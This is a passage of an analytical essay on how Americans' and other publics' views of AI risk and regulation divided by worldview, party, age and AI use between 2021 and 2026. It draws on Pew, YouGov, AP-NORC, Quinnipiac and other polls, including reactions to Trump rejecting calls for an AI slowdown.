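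These figures are not an estimate for the United States. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 23 countries at a time and tested it on the one left out. It was right about 65% of the time, and in four countries it did little better than guessing. If the relationship between values and views of AI varies by country, profiles that span all 24 could hide a stronger division in one of them.

### What left and right want from regulation

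Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked at ideology more directly. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 5.3 (5.4 in the United States).

The researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between proposals for regulating AI, each with a random combination of features. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the combinations were random, safety proposals were otherwise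 much like innovation proposals, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose it if it came from governments, and likewise if it applied internationally. Safety was the more popular aim in all three areas of use and in every country, although in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

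Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would more strongly prefer government rules to rules written by companies. The difference was modest, and left and right also had similar preferences about safety and national or international rules. On the general question, people on the left scored 0.09 points higher than people in the centre and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

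Perceived risk predicted support for regulation much better than ideology did. Ideology may still matter, because the comparison on the general question held perceived risk constant. If being left-wing made people more worried about AI, and worry made them want regulation, ideology's effect would appear as an effect of worry.

The result also combines seven countries, and Americans make up only a seventh of the sample. "Left" and "right" may have little to do with views of AI in China but a good deal to do with them in the United States, where the parties still differ on regulation, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The result suggests that ideology is a weak predictor on average across these countries, but it may be a stronger one in some of them.

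### Why a weak average can hide a strong division

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that values helped predict views of AI, while the two later studies found that views differed little by profile or ideology. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things.

Like the nanotechnology experiments, Flanders and Nungsari's survey measured only people's overall verdict. Suppose that, of 100 egalitarians, 40 think AI is bad because of what companies will do with it and 10 because it might escape control, and that these numbers are reversed among 100 hierarchists. Half of each group thinks AI is bad, so the overall verdict shows no division, even though the two groups fear mostly different things. Nobody has shown that worldviews divide people this way, but the conservatives who disliked AI in general and favoured it for the police show that an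 overall answer can mislead.

People also seem to have a general level of worry. Palm and colleagues asked about eight possible outcomes, including a job under threat, faked election footage and robots that become conscious, and people who worried about one tended to worry about the others. This general tendency could easily be much stronger than any effect of worldview, but worldview might still affect which outcome worries a person most.

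Ideology is also a poor substitute for worldview. Lundgren and Tallberg measured it with three questions, about income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibility for people. These overlap with individualism and the economic side of egalitarianism but don't cover race, sex or respect for authority, so a weak result for ideology is little evidence about hierarchists. The 2021 survey shows that the distinction can matter, since someone who knew only that individualists tend to be conservative would have wrongly expected them to view AI less favourably.

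The third reason is that few of the 24 countries are likely to have had a long-running argument between parties about AI when the interviews began. Flanders and Nungsari cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ordinary people's opinions fit together much less neatly than politicians' do. Opinions become more consistent when parties compete over an issue or elites signal their positions on it for a long time. An American who knows a neighbour's party can make a good guess at the neighbour's view of climate change, partly because the parties have argued about it for decades.

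If this explanation is right, opinion should become more sorted as parties take sides. That would fit an explanation based on elite cues better than one based on worldview alone, because worldview should divide people even before politicians take positions. The nanotechnology surveys suggest a view between the two, since worldview made almost no difference there until people had read about the risks and benefits.

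### The survey that is missing

None of these four studies measures people's worldviews alongside their concern about misalignment, labour displacement and power concentration. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used worldview scales but asked about AI's benefits, uses and rules. Automation was one of the six uses, power concentration came up only indirectly, through policing and weapons, and misalignment did not come up.

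Palm and colleagues came closer with a list of worries that included losing a job to AI, conscious robots and police using AI to target certain communities. But they averaged these with five other worries into a single score and did not use worldview scales. Worry about conscious robots is also a poor measure of worry about misalignment, because a conscious robot could still be obedient and a robot could be out of control without being conscious.

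The missing survey would not be hard to run. Researchers could test the wording of Kahan's short form, add it to a poll, and ask people how likely each of the three dangers is and which one matters most. A sample of about 1,200 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.08, the average that earlier researchers found between hierarchy and fear of environmental risks. They would need more people to show that worldview is more strongly correlated with views of one danger than another, because that means comparing two weak correlations. Pollsters already ask about these dangers separately, but they usually break down the answers by party, not worldview.

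## How Republicans and Democrats changed places on AI, 2021 to 2026

Party is a cruder measure than worldview, but pollsters have recorded it alongside opinions of AI since 2021, so it shows how those opinions have changed. In 2021 Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, although Kahan's theory would predict that they worry less, since individualists and hierarchists tend to dismiss the dangers of new technology. By 2026 Democrats were giving the more worried answers to most pollsters' questions.

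### One question, six years

The longest series comes from Pew, which asks a random national panel whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share within each party changed much more than the total. In this table, as in Pew's analysis, each party includes independents who lean towards it.

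| More concerned than excited | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43–45% | −12 to −14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on the other two figures and the assumption that the parties were roughly equal in size. The 2023 figure is calculated from Pew Research Center's report of a nine-point fall between 2023 and 2025.

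From 2021 to 2023, concern about AI rose by 15 points among Democrats and by about as much among Republicans. Over the next two years, it rose another 5 points among Democrats but fell 9 among Republicans. Coppock's research on persuasion suggests that news about AI should push both parties the same way, as ChatGPT apparently did. When the parties move in opposite directions, the cause is more likely to be something they see differently.

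Pew's June 2026 update broke the answers down by age, not party, so this series shows Democrats catching up with Republicans but doesn't show them overtaking.

The parties already disagreed about whom to trust with AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

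### Polls that do not form one series

Other pollsters cover the period after June 2025, but they asked different questions. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, which implies a rise of perhaps 3 points among Republicans.

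Pew found that Republican concern fell over much the same period. Both results can be right, because Pew's question weighs concern against excitement, while Fox's is only about worry. A Republican who became slightly more worried and much more excited would count as more worried in Fox's poll and less concerned in Pew's.

The party gap also depends on the subject of the question. In 2025, Pew found no real party gap in general concern about AI, but *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found a 13-point gap over AI's environmental impact. That was the smallest gap for any industry in the poll. The parties disagree about the environment whatever the technology, so a question about AI's environmental impact partly measures that older disagreement.

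In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. In May, 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, and in July 56% said it was advancing too quickly. The real fall was probably smaller, because the answers in May add up to 100%, while about one person in nine in July gave none of the three main answers. Some of the people who said "too fast" in May would probably have said they were unsure if they had been offered the choice.

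The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of companies' reputations, also came out in May. Axios reported that 44% of Republicans, but only 35% of Democrats, saw AI more positively than a year earlier. More Democrats than Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

In June the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, asked likely voters whether the government should formally review the most advanced models before companies release them widely. Support was 76% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans, according to *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA Today report reprinted in the Miami Herald.

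| Question in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, May) | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| AI will harm my career and wages (Axios, May) | 40% | 32% | +8 |
| Government should review advanced models before release (Miami Herald, June) | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, July) | 68% | 56% | +12 |

These figures should not be read as a trend, but Democrats were warier than Republicans on all four questions, by broadly similar amounts. On three of the questions, most Republicans were wary too.

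Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In an NBC News poll from early March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats. A third thought neither party would handle it well, and another 24% saw little difference between them.

### How a leader's message becomes an opinion

One explanation for the reversal is that people follow their party's leaders. In Zaller's account, whether a message reaches someone depends mostly on how closely that person follows politics. People reject messages that clash with their values or loyalties, but only if they notice the clash, and cues from political leaders help them notice it. Someone who hears that fears of AI are exaggerated may not know whether to agree until they learn which politician said it.

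The chance that a message persuades someone is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it. If a Republican president said that fears of AI are exaggerated, for example, a voter would have to both hear the claim and accept it to be persuaded.

| Listener | Receives it | Accepts it, if received | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican who follows politics | 90% | 70% | 63% |
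| Republican who does not | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Democrat who follows politics | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Democrat who does not | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The message opens a 54-point gap between the attentive Republicans and Democrats, but only a 6-point gap between the inattentive ones. So if cues caused the reversal, it should be largest among people who follow politics closely. We can't test this with the reported results, because these pollsters broke them down by party and age, not by attention to politics.

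Zaller's account also implies that parties will not move apart if their politicians send similar messages. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 or so in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials from the two parties had similar expectations of what AI would do, but disagreed more about policy. Local officials are not party leaders, but their answers suggest that Republican politicians had not settled on opposing regulation in 2023, when concern was rising among both parties' voters.

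### After the change of administration

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry. If Republicans take cues from him, their concern about AI should have fallen, and it fell nine points over two years. That is weak evidence by itself, because those two years include the last part of Joe Biden's presidency as well as Trump's first months back in office.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) has a better comparison. It gives the shares of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

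| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| Government | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Companies | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The parties did change places on confidence in the U.S. government, and the gap moved by 29 points. But this is a poor test of elite cues, because "the U.S. government" meant Biden's administration in 2024 and Trump's in 2026. A Democrat could lose confidence in it without changing any belief about AI.

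The question about companies is more useful, because the election did not replace the companies. The gap between the parties on that question moved by 13 points, less than half as much, from no difference to a clear one. That is roughly what you would expect if Trump's support for the industry reassured Republicans and put Democrats off.

Republicans may instead have become less worried about AI because they trusted the president. Someone who thinks he will deal with any problem can worry less about AI without having heard anything he said about it. That trust would produce the same figures as a cue from him. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can look at what happens when a president takes a position that his own voters don't already hold.

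### After Trump rejected a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Two days later, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day, 14 September, he dismissed calls for new guardrails and wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

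His stated reason was that China would gain an advantage. This was an unusually clear elite cue, and a pollster began surveying voters the next day. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports the results of that online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Asked what they prioritised most on AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats.

Republicans did not automatically support Trump on AI. While 77% approved of how he was handling his job, only 40% approved of his AI policy, with 42% unsure and 18% disapproving.

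Many Republicans may not have received the cue, in Zaller's terms. Only 42% thought that Trump put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were unsure. Two days is a short time for news to spread, and some people probably assume that a president they like agrees with them.

Republicans were also hearing different views from within their party. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) described Trump as at odds with much of the party that week. His own record was mixed too, because in June he had signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit their models for a federal security review.

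The evidence does not include a question that a pollster asked Republicans in the same words shortly before and shortly after 13 September. The closest comparison is between two polls about the speed of AI development. In July, 63% of all adults told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll, published in October, in which 64% thought it was developing too fast. The pollsters and the wording differ, and a steady total can hide parties moving in opposite directions, as it did between 2023 and 2025.

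One result from that month does look like the effect of a cue. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans surveyed on 18–21 September called the risks of AI "very serious". That 24-point gap is twice as large as the gaps on speed and review. But without an earlier reading, nobody can tell how much of it existed before Trump spoke. People can also want safety to come first without thinking the risks very serious, just as they wear seat belts on short trips.

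So the September polls rule out only a strong version of the theory, that Republican voters promptly adopt the president's priorities. A slower or smaller effect is quite possible. Trump's remarks had two days to influence people before the September polls, while the change of administration had more than a year before Pew asked about companies again in February 2026.

### Age, jobs, executives and experience

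Young adults lean Democratic and have become more worried about AI, so part of the party shift could be a shift by age. Pew's figures allow a rough check. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 5 points among people under 30 and did not change among those aged 30 to 49. It fell by 7 points among those aged 50 to 64 and by 5 points among those 65 and older.

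These changes are in the right direction but too small to explain the party shift. Even if every Democrat were under 30 and every Republican were between 50 and 64, the party gap would have moved by only 12 points, and it moved by 14. Both parties have plenty of members of every age, so age can account for only a small part of the shift.

Age may explain more of the later changes. Concern among people under 30 rose another 8 points by June 2026, to 55%, while it fell to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans became less favourable towards AI that year, especially young adults. In the NBC poll, AI's net favourability was −44 among men aged 18 to 34 and −41 among women of that age, compared with +2 among men over 50.

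Fear for one's own job is a weaker explanation. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analysed Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers from 2024 and 2025. Democrats worked in occupations where language models could help with slightly more of the tasks, but 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought that technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

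The Harris poll found a larger gap, 40% to 32%, on a question about harm to careers and wages. People can expect lower pay or fewer openings without expecting to be replaced, so the broader question probably measures more of the worry. But the difference in the kinds of jobs that Democrats and Republicans do was about the same at the end of 2025 as in the spring of 2024. That difference therefore can't easily explain why their opinions changed, and it gives no reason for Republicans to have become calmer.

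Dislike of technology executives fits the timing better. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said people were dividing over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy", rule by a clique of rich men in the technology industry.

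For Anthropic, however, the gap was only 1 point. Anthropic sells much the same product as OpenAI, and its chief executive is also rich. The obvious difference is that Anthropic had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift limits on surveillance and weapons uses of its models. This suggests Democrats were reacting more to companies' closeness to Trump than to AI companies in general. If so, they dislike executives partly because they follow elite cues in reverse, growing suspicious of whatever Trump embraces.

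One company is weak evidence for that, and Anthropic was also less familiar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 6% of adults used its chatbot Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT. Some respondents may have known too little about Anthropic to hold a partisan view of it.

Finally, Democrats use AI more often than Republicans do, at least at work, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their distrust of it. According to Bloom and Makridis, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work daily or a few times a week in the last quarter of 2025, up from 13.2% and 9.6% in the spring of 2024. The Democratic share doubled while Democrats were losing confidence in the companies that make AI. That is hard to reconcile with the view that familiarity wins people over, which some held about nanotechnology.

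Democrats use AI more mainly because of their education and the work they do. In the Gallup data, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. Across all the surveys, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use AI often. When Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, the difference shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. After they also controlled for broad occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often. Some Democrats may be avoiding a tool they distrust, but Bloom and Makridis did not test this.

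## Which AI risks divided Americans in the polls of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, pollsters asked Americans about specific dangers of AI and sometimes about what they would give up to avoid them. Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more about some dangers than others. The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the danger. Republicans and Democrats barely differed on a question about keeping AI under human control, while liberals and conservatives differed by 17 points on one about AI ending humanity.

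### Worry by worry

AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that the Associated Press shares with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. They belonged to a panel that the institute recruits at random, which makes the sample less likely to consist mainly of people who like filling in surveys. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly.

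The centre also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 80% of adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect American workers. Similar shares of both parties gave these answers, but they differed on other goals. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Democrats cared more about minimising environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about growing the economy and competing with countries such as China.

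The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, and The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals and conservatives rather than political parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) has figures on people's fears about their own jobs, from a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March.

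The October figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Progressive groups sponsor Navigator, which also publishes advice on political messages, so it has a reason to ask questions that suit their side. Its main finding, that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI, is probably still sound, because Rasmussen Reports got a similar result. Rasmussen's polls have often shown Republicans doing better than other pollsters' have, and its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64% of likely voters think the government needs to regulate AI.

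| Answer | Source | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 64% | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | The Express Tribune, September | 63% | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| I am concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov, September | – | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| I worry that AI could cost me my job or some of my hours | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 28% | 37% | 21% | +16 |
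| I oppose new data centres in my area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 57% | 38% | +19 |
| I am more anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research, October | 40% | 46% | 34% | +12 |
| Keeping AI under human control is highly important | Labow, September | About 80% | Similar | Similar | Small |
| Protecting workers is highly important | Labow, September | About 80% | Similar | Similar | Small |
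| Minimising environmental harm is highly important | Fortune, September | Most | Higher | Lower | Positive |
| Competing with China is highly important | Fortune, September | Just under half | Lower | Higher | Negative |

In the second row, "Democrats" are people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and "Republicans" are people who voted for Donald Trump. In the third row, the labels mean liberals and conservatives. These groups overlap with the parties but leave out many moderates and non-voters, so the gaps in these two rows are only roughly comparable with those in the other rows.

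The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans over the pace of AI is much too large to be chance. AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. The margin for the difference between them is √(4.3² + 4.7²), or about 6.4 points, so the true gap is probably between 16 and 28 points. The parties' similar results on human control don't rule out a real difference of four or five points, because a sample of this size could easily fail to detect one.

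How often people used AI divided them more than party did. In Navigator Research's poll, 58% of people who never or rarely used AI were more anxious than hopeful about it, compared with 26% of frequent users. That 32-point gap is nearly three times the party gap. Women were more anxious than men by 11 points, and Democrats were more anxious than Republicans by slightly more. Anxious people may avoid AI, so the usage gap doesn't prove that using it reassures people.

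### Losing control, or losing to someone with AI

Three of the questions in the table concern misalignment or the disaster it might lead to. They produced a small gap, a gap of 10 and a gap of 17, partly because they measure different things. A question about what the government should make sure of measures people's goals, and someone who thinks AI will almost certainly stay under control can still want the government to keep it there.

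Politico asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity, and its headline figure included people who saw only a moderate risk. In that poll, 17% thought this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Together they make up the 63% that Politico described as seeing a real possibility. Without the moderate answers, the figure is 37%. If the parties differ mainly in how strongly they feel, combining these answers will hide much of the difference. The wide party gap in September over whether AI's risks are "very serious" suggests that they do differ in this way, although that question was about AI's risks in general.

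In YouGov's polls, concern that AI would end humanity differed little by ideology in 2023, at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By September 2026 it had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Coppock's work on persuasion suggests that the warnings of those three years should have raised concern on both sides. Conservatives may have heard as many reassurances as warnings, or their concern may have risen and then fallen after Trump took office, but two polls three years apart can't show which explanation is right.

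Some people who fear that AI threatens humanity's survival worry more about human misuse than about misalignment. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

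These answers are compatible. Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of respondents must have been concerned about survival and also more worried about human misuse than misalignment. They may think the threat to humanity would come from a person who uses AI to make a weapon. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. So most people fear misalignment when a pollster asks about it alone, but only a third fear it more than misuse.

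The "humans" in the question could be swindlers, terrorists, a foreign army, a company or the respondent's own government, so the 52% are not necessarily people who fear power concentration. An egalitarian who fears a company and an individualist who fears the state would have given the same answer.

These pollsters measured worry about power concentration less directly than the other two worries. The closest they came was asking about the people who would hold the power. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that executives who say AI could kill everyone believe it, while 26% thought they say so as marketing.

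### Protecting workers and fearing for one's own job

Democrats and Republicans appear to share a worry about labour displacement when pollsters ask about the government's goals, but appear divided when pollsters ask about people's own jobs. The 16-point gap in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey understates the difference among workers, because it includes the 33% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats who were not working. Among the rest, about 51% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours.

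Gallup had found almost no party gap when it surveyed workers in 2024 and 2025, but it asked about losing a job altogether within five years, which is a much more demanding question. Some of the difference may also be a real change since then.

Republicans may want the government to protect workers, despite feeling safe themselves, because they are thinking of other people's jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, far more than were worried about their own. Some Republicans may also have endorsed "protecting U.S. workers" because the phrase has been a theme of Trump's campaigns, usually in connection with trade and immigration. Kahan's theory would predict that hierarchical communitarians fear for workers while hierarchical individualists do not, which could also produce this pattern among Republicans, but none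 of these pollsters used worldview scales.

The environmental results are easier to explain, since the parties disagreed about environmental harm long before AI. Yet data centres have opponents in both parties. Among Republicans, 38% opposed new ones in their area and 28% supported them. People who don't care about the climate can still object to the noise, construction and higher electricity bills that a data centre can bring.

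### When caution means falling behind China

In the most revealing questions, people had to weigh caution against the potential benefits of AI. Politico's pollsters asked whether AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Overall, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Among Harris voters, 58% chose the pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

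The 14-point gap is only a little wider than the 10-point gap over whether AI might destroy humanity, and chance could account for the difference. The level of support changed more clearly, since at least 16% of Trump voters and 12% of Harris voters saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose a pause. The words "good enough" may also have attracted people who were content with the AI they had.

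*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that people were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the lead over other countries first. Most of them saw a real danger, but many were unwilling to let another country get ahead to avoid it, so a poll that asked only about the danger would have suggested that the two sides largely agreed.

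Likely voters in *Trump and AI* had to choose between safety and innovation, with no mention of China. They chose safety by 76% to 12%, and the party gap was only 7 points. A forced choice is therefore not enough to divide people unless it makes them give up something that one side values more.

Mentioning China isn't enough to divide Americans either. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 poll in which registered voters chose between a careful approach, to manage potential risks to the country, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose the careful approach, including majorities of all the main groups. But voters in that poll could choose caution and still assume that the United States would keep its lead, an assumption that Politico's question made harder.

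The polls were nine months apart, and in between Trump made competition with China his main argument against a slowdown. Some Republicans may have learned from him to see caution and leadership as opposites. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of his argument, a pollster would have to put each version of the question to a random half of the same sample. Until someone does, I think the wording is the more likely reason so large a majority disappeared, though Trump's argument may explain part of the party gap.

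Most people will accept slower AI progress for the sake of safety if nobody mentions a rival. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% would not. With support that high, the parties are unlikely to be on opposite sides. Even if Republicans were 30% of the sample and made up all of the 14% who did not support the standards, 16 out of every 30 Republicans, just over half, would have supported them.

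Support for caution also depends on which cautious options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% chose a pause, but people who wanted companies to be more careful without stopping had no suitable answer. Quinnipiac offered four views on the pace of development. In its poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety and 47% wanted them to slow down, a total of 77%. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

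### Agreement that costs nothing

Ratings of importance have the opposite weakness, because people can rate every goal highly. Majorities gave high ratings to four of AP-NORC's goals, including minimising environmental harm and growing the economy. About half rated promoting innovation highly, though it can conflict with caution about AI. Americans do share support for human control, but politicians can't tell from these ratings what trade-offs voters would accept for it.

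People can also mean different things by "human control". One person may want a regulator to approve each new model, while another wants American generals to keep the final say over weapons. Both would rate human control "extremely important", and their disagreement would emerge only when somebody proposed a law.

In Navigator Research's poll, a majority of respondents were concerned about each danger on the list, from cyberattacks to energy costs. But when they could pick only two areas of concern, the top choice, safety and security, got 44%, followed by the economy and society with 35% each. The safety and security category combines scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so the 44% could include many people who have never worried about misalignment.

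Voters also weigh AI against other issues, and few rank it near the top. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

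Some people may not care. Others may have given the pollster an answer about extinction that they hadn't thought about before, as Zaller's account would suggest, and others may believe that nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and, according to Fortune, added that he could do nothing to control AI and that it was going to evolve. His view is close to the fatalism that Douglas included in her theory and Kahan left out of his.

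But the ranking is changing. In December 2025 only 7% of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among the five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, which put AI level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, at 61%. Respondents could pick only five issues, so this rise is better evidence of growing concern than a rise in the share who call AI "very important" would be.

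The order of questions can also affect answers. AP-NORC first asked whether the country was heading in the right direction and whether people approved of Trump, which may have reminded them of their party before they thought about AI. But such questions don't always produce a wide gap between the parties. *Trump and AI* asked about Trump's job performance and then his AI policy immediately before the choice between safety and innovation, and most Republicans still chose safety.

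### Which party people trust with AI

Polls differed on which party the public trusted more on AI, mainly because they gave respondents different answers to choose from. In an April survey of 1,001 registered voters, nearly everyone chose a party (Fox News, 2026). NBC's March poll let people say that neither party would do well or that there was little difference between them (Washington Times, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) covered a New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September.

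| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Neither party | Little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Times, March | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | – | – |
| Rothschild, September | 40% | 42% | – | – |
| Labow, September | 23% | 21% | 39% | – |

Neither party leads by more than the margin of error in any of these polls. When people could reject both parties, only about a fifth chose each one. The larger shares in the other two polls probably include many people who trust neither party but chose one because the pollster asked them to.

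The exception is Rasmussen Reports, which surveyed 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September and described the Democratic advantage on AI as significant. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from 29 September, also found independents siding with Democrats on AI. Both polls followed Trump's rejection of a slowdown, while the New York Times/Siena poll came out only two days after he first spoke. The evidence that his remarks erased the Republicans' small lead is weak, because AP-NORC interviewed people later than Rasmussen did and found the parties almost level.

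Some of the Democratic advantage may have little to do with AI. Democrats led by 51% to 39% in Quinnipiac's poll on voting for the House of Representatives, and voters who prefer a party tend to trust it on most subjects. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on the economy by 7 points, the cost of living by 8, immigration by 7 and the deficit by 10, and trailed only on AI.

Age divided people much more than the national result suggests. Rothschild reported that Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 points among those aged 18 to 29. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women.

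Trump's own ratings on AI were poor, but they too depended on the answers each poll offered. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. In *Trump and AI*, 19% of likely voters approved, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. The two samples differ, but many people who disapprove when they have to choose would probably say they were not sure if they could. Either party can win these people over more easily than the 67% figure implies.

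Voters are clearer about wanting stricter AI rules than about who should provide them. Quinnipiac found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. In October, majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation. Support was lowest among independents, so it does not decline steadily from left to right.

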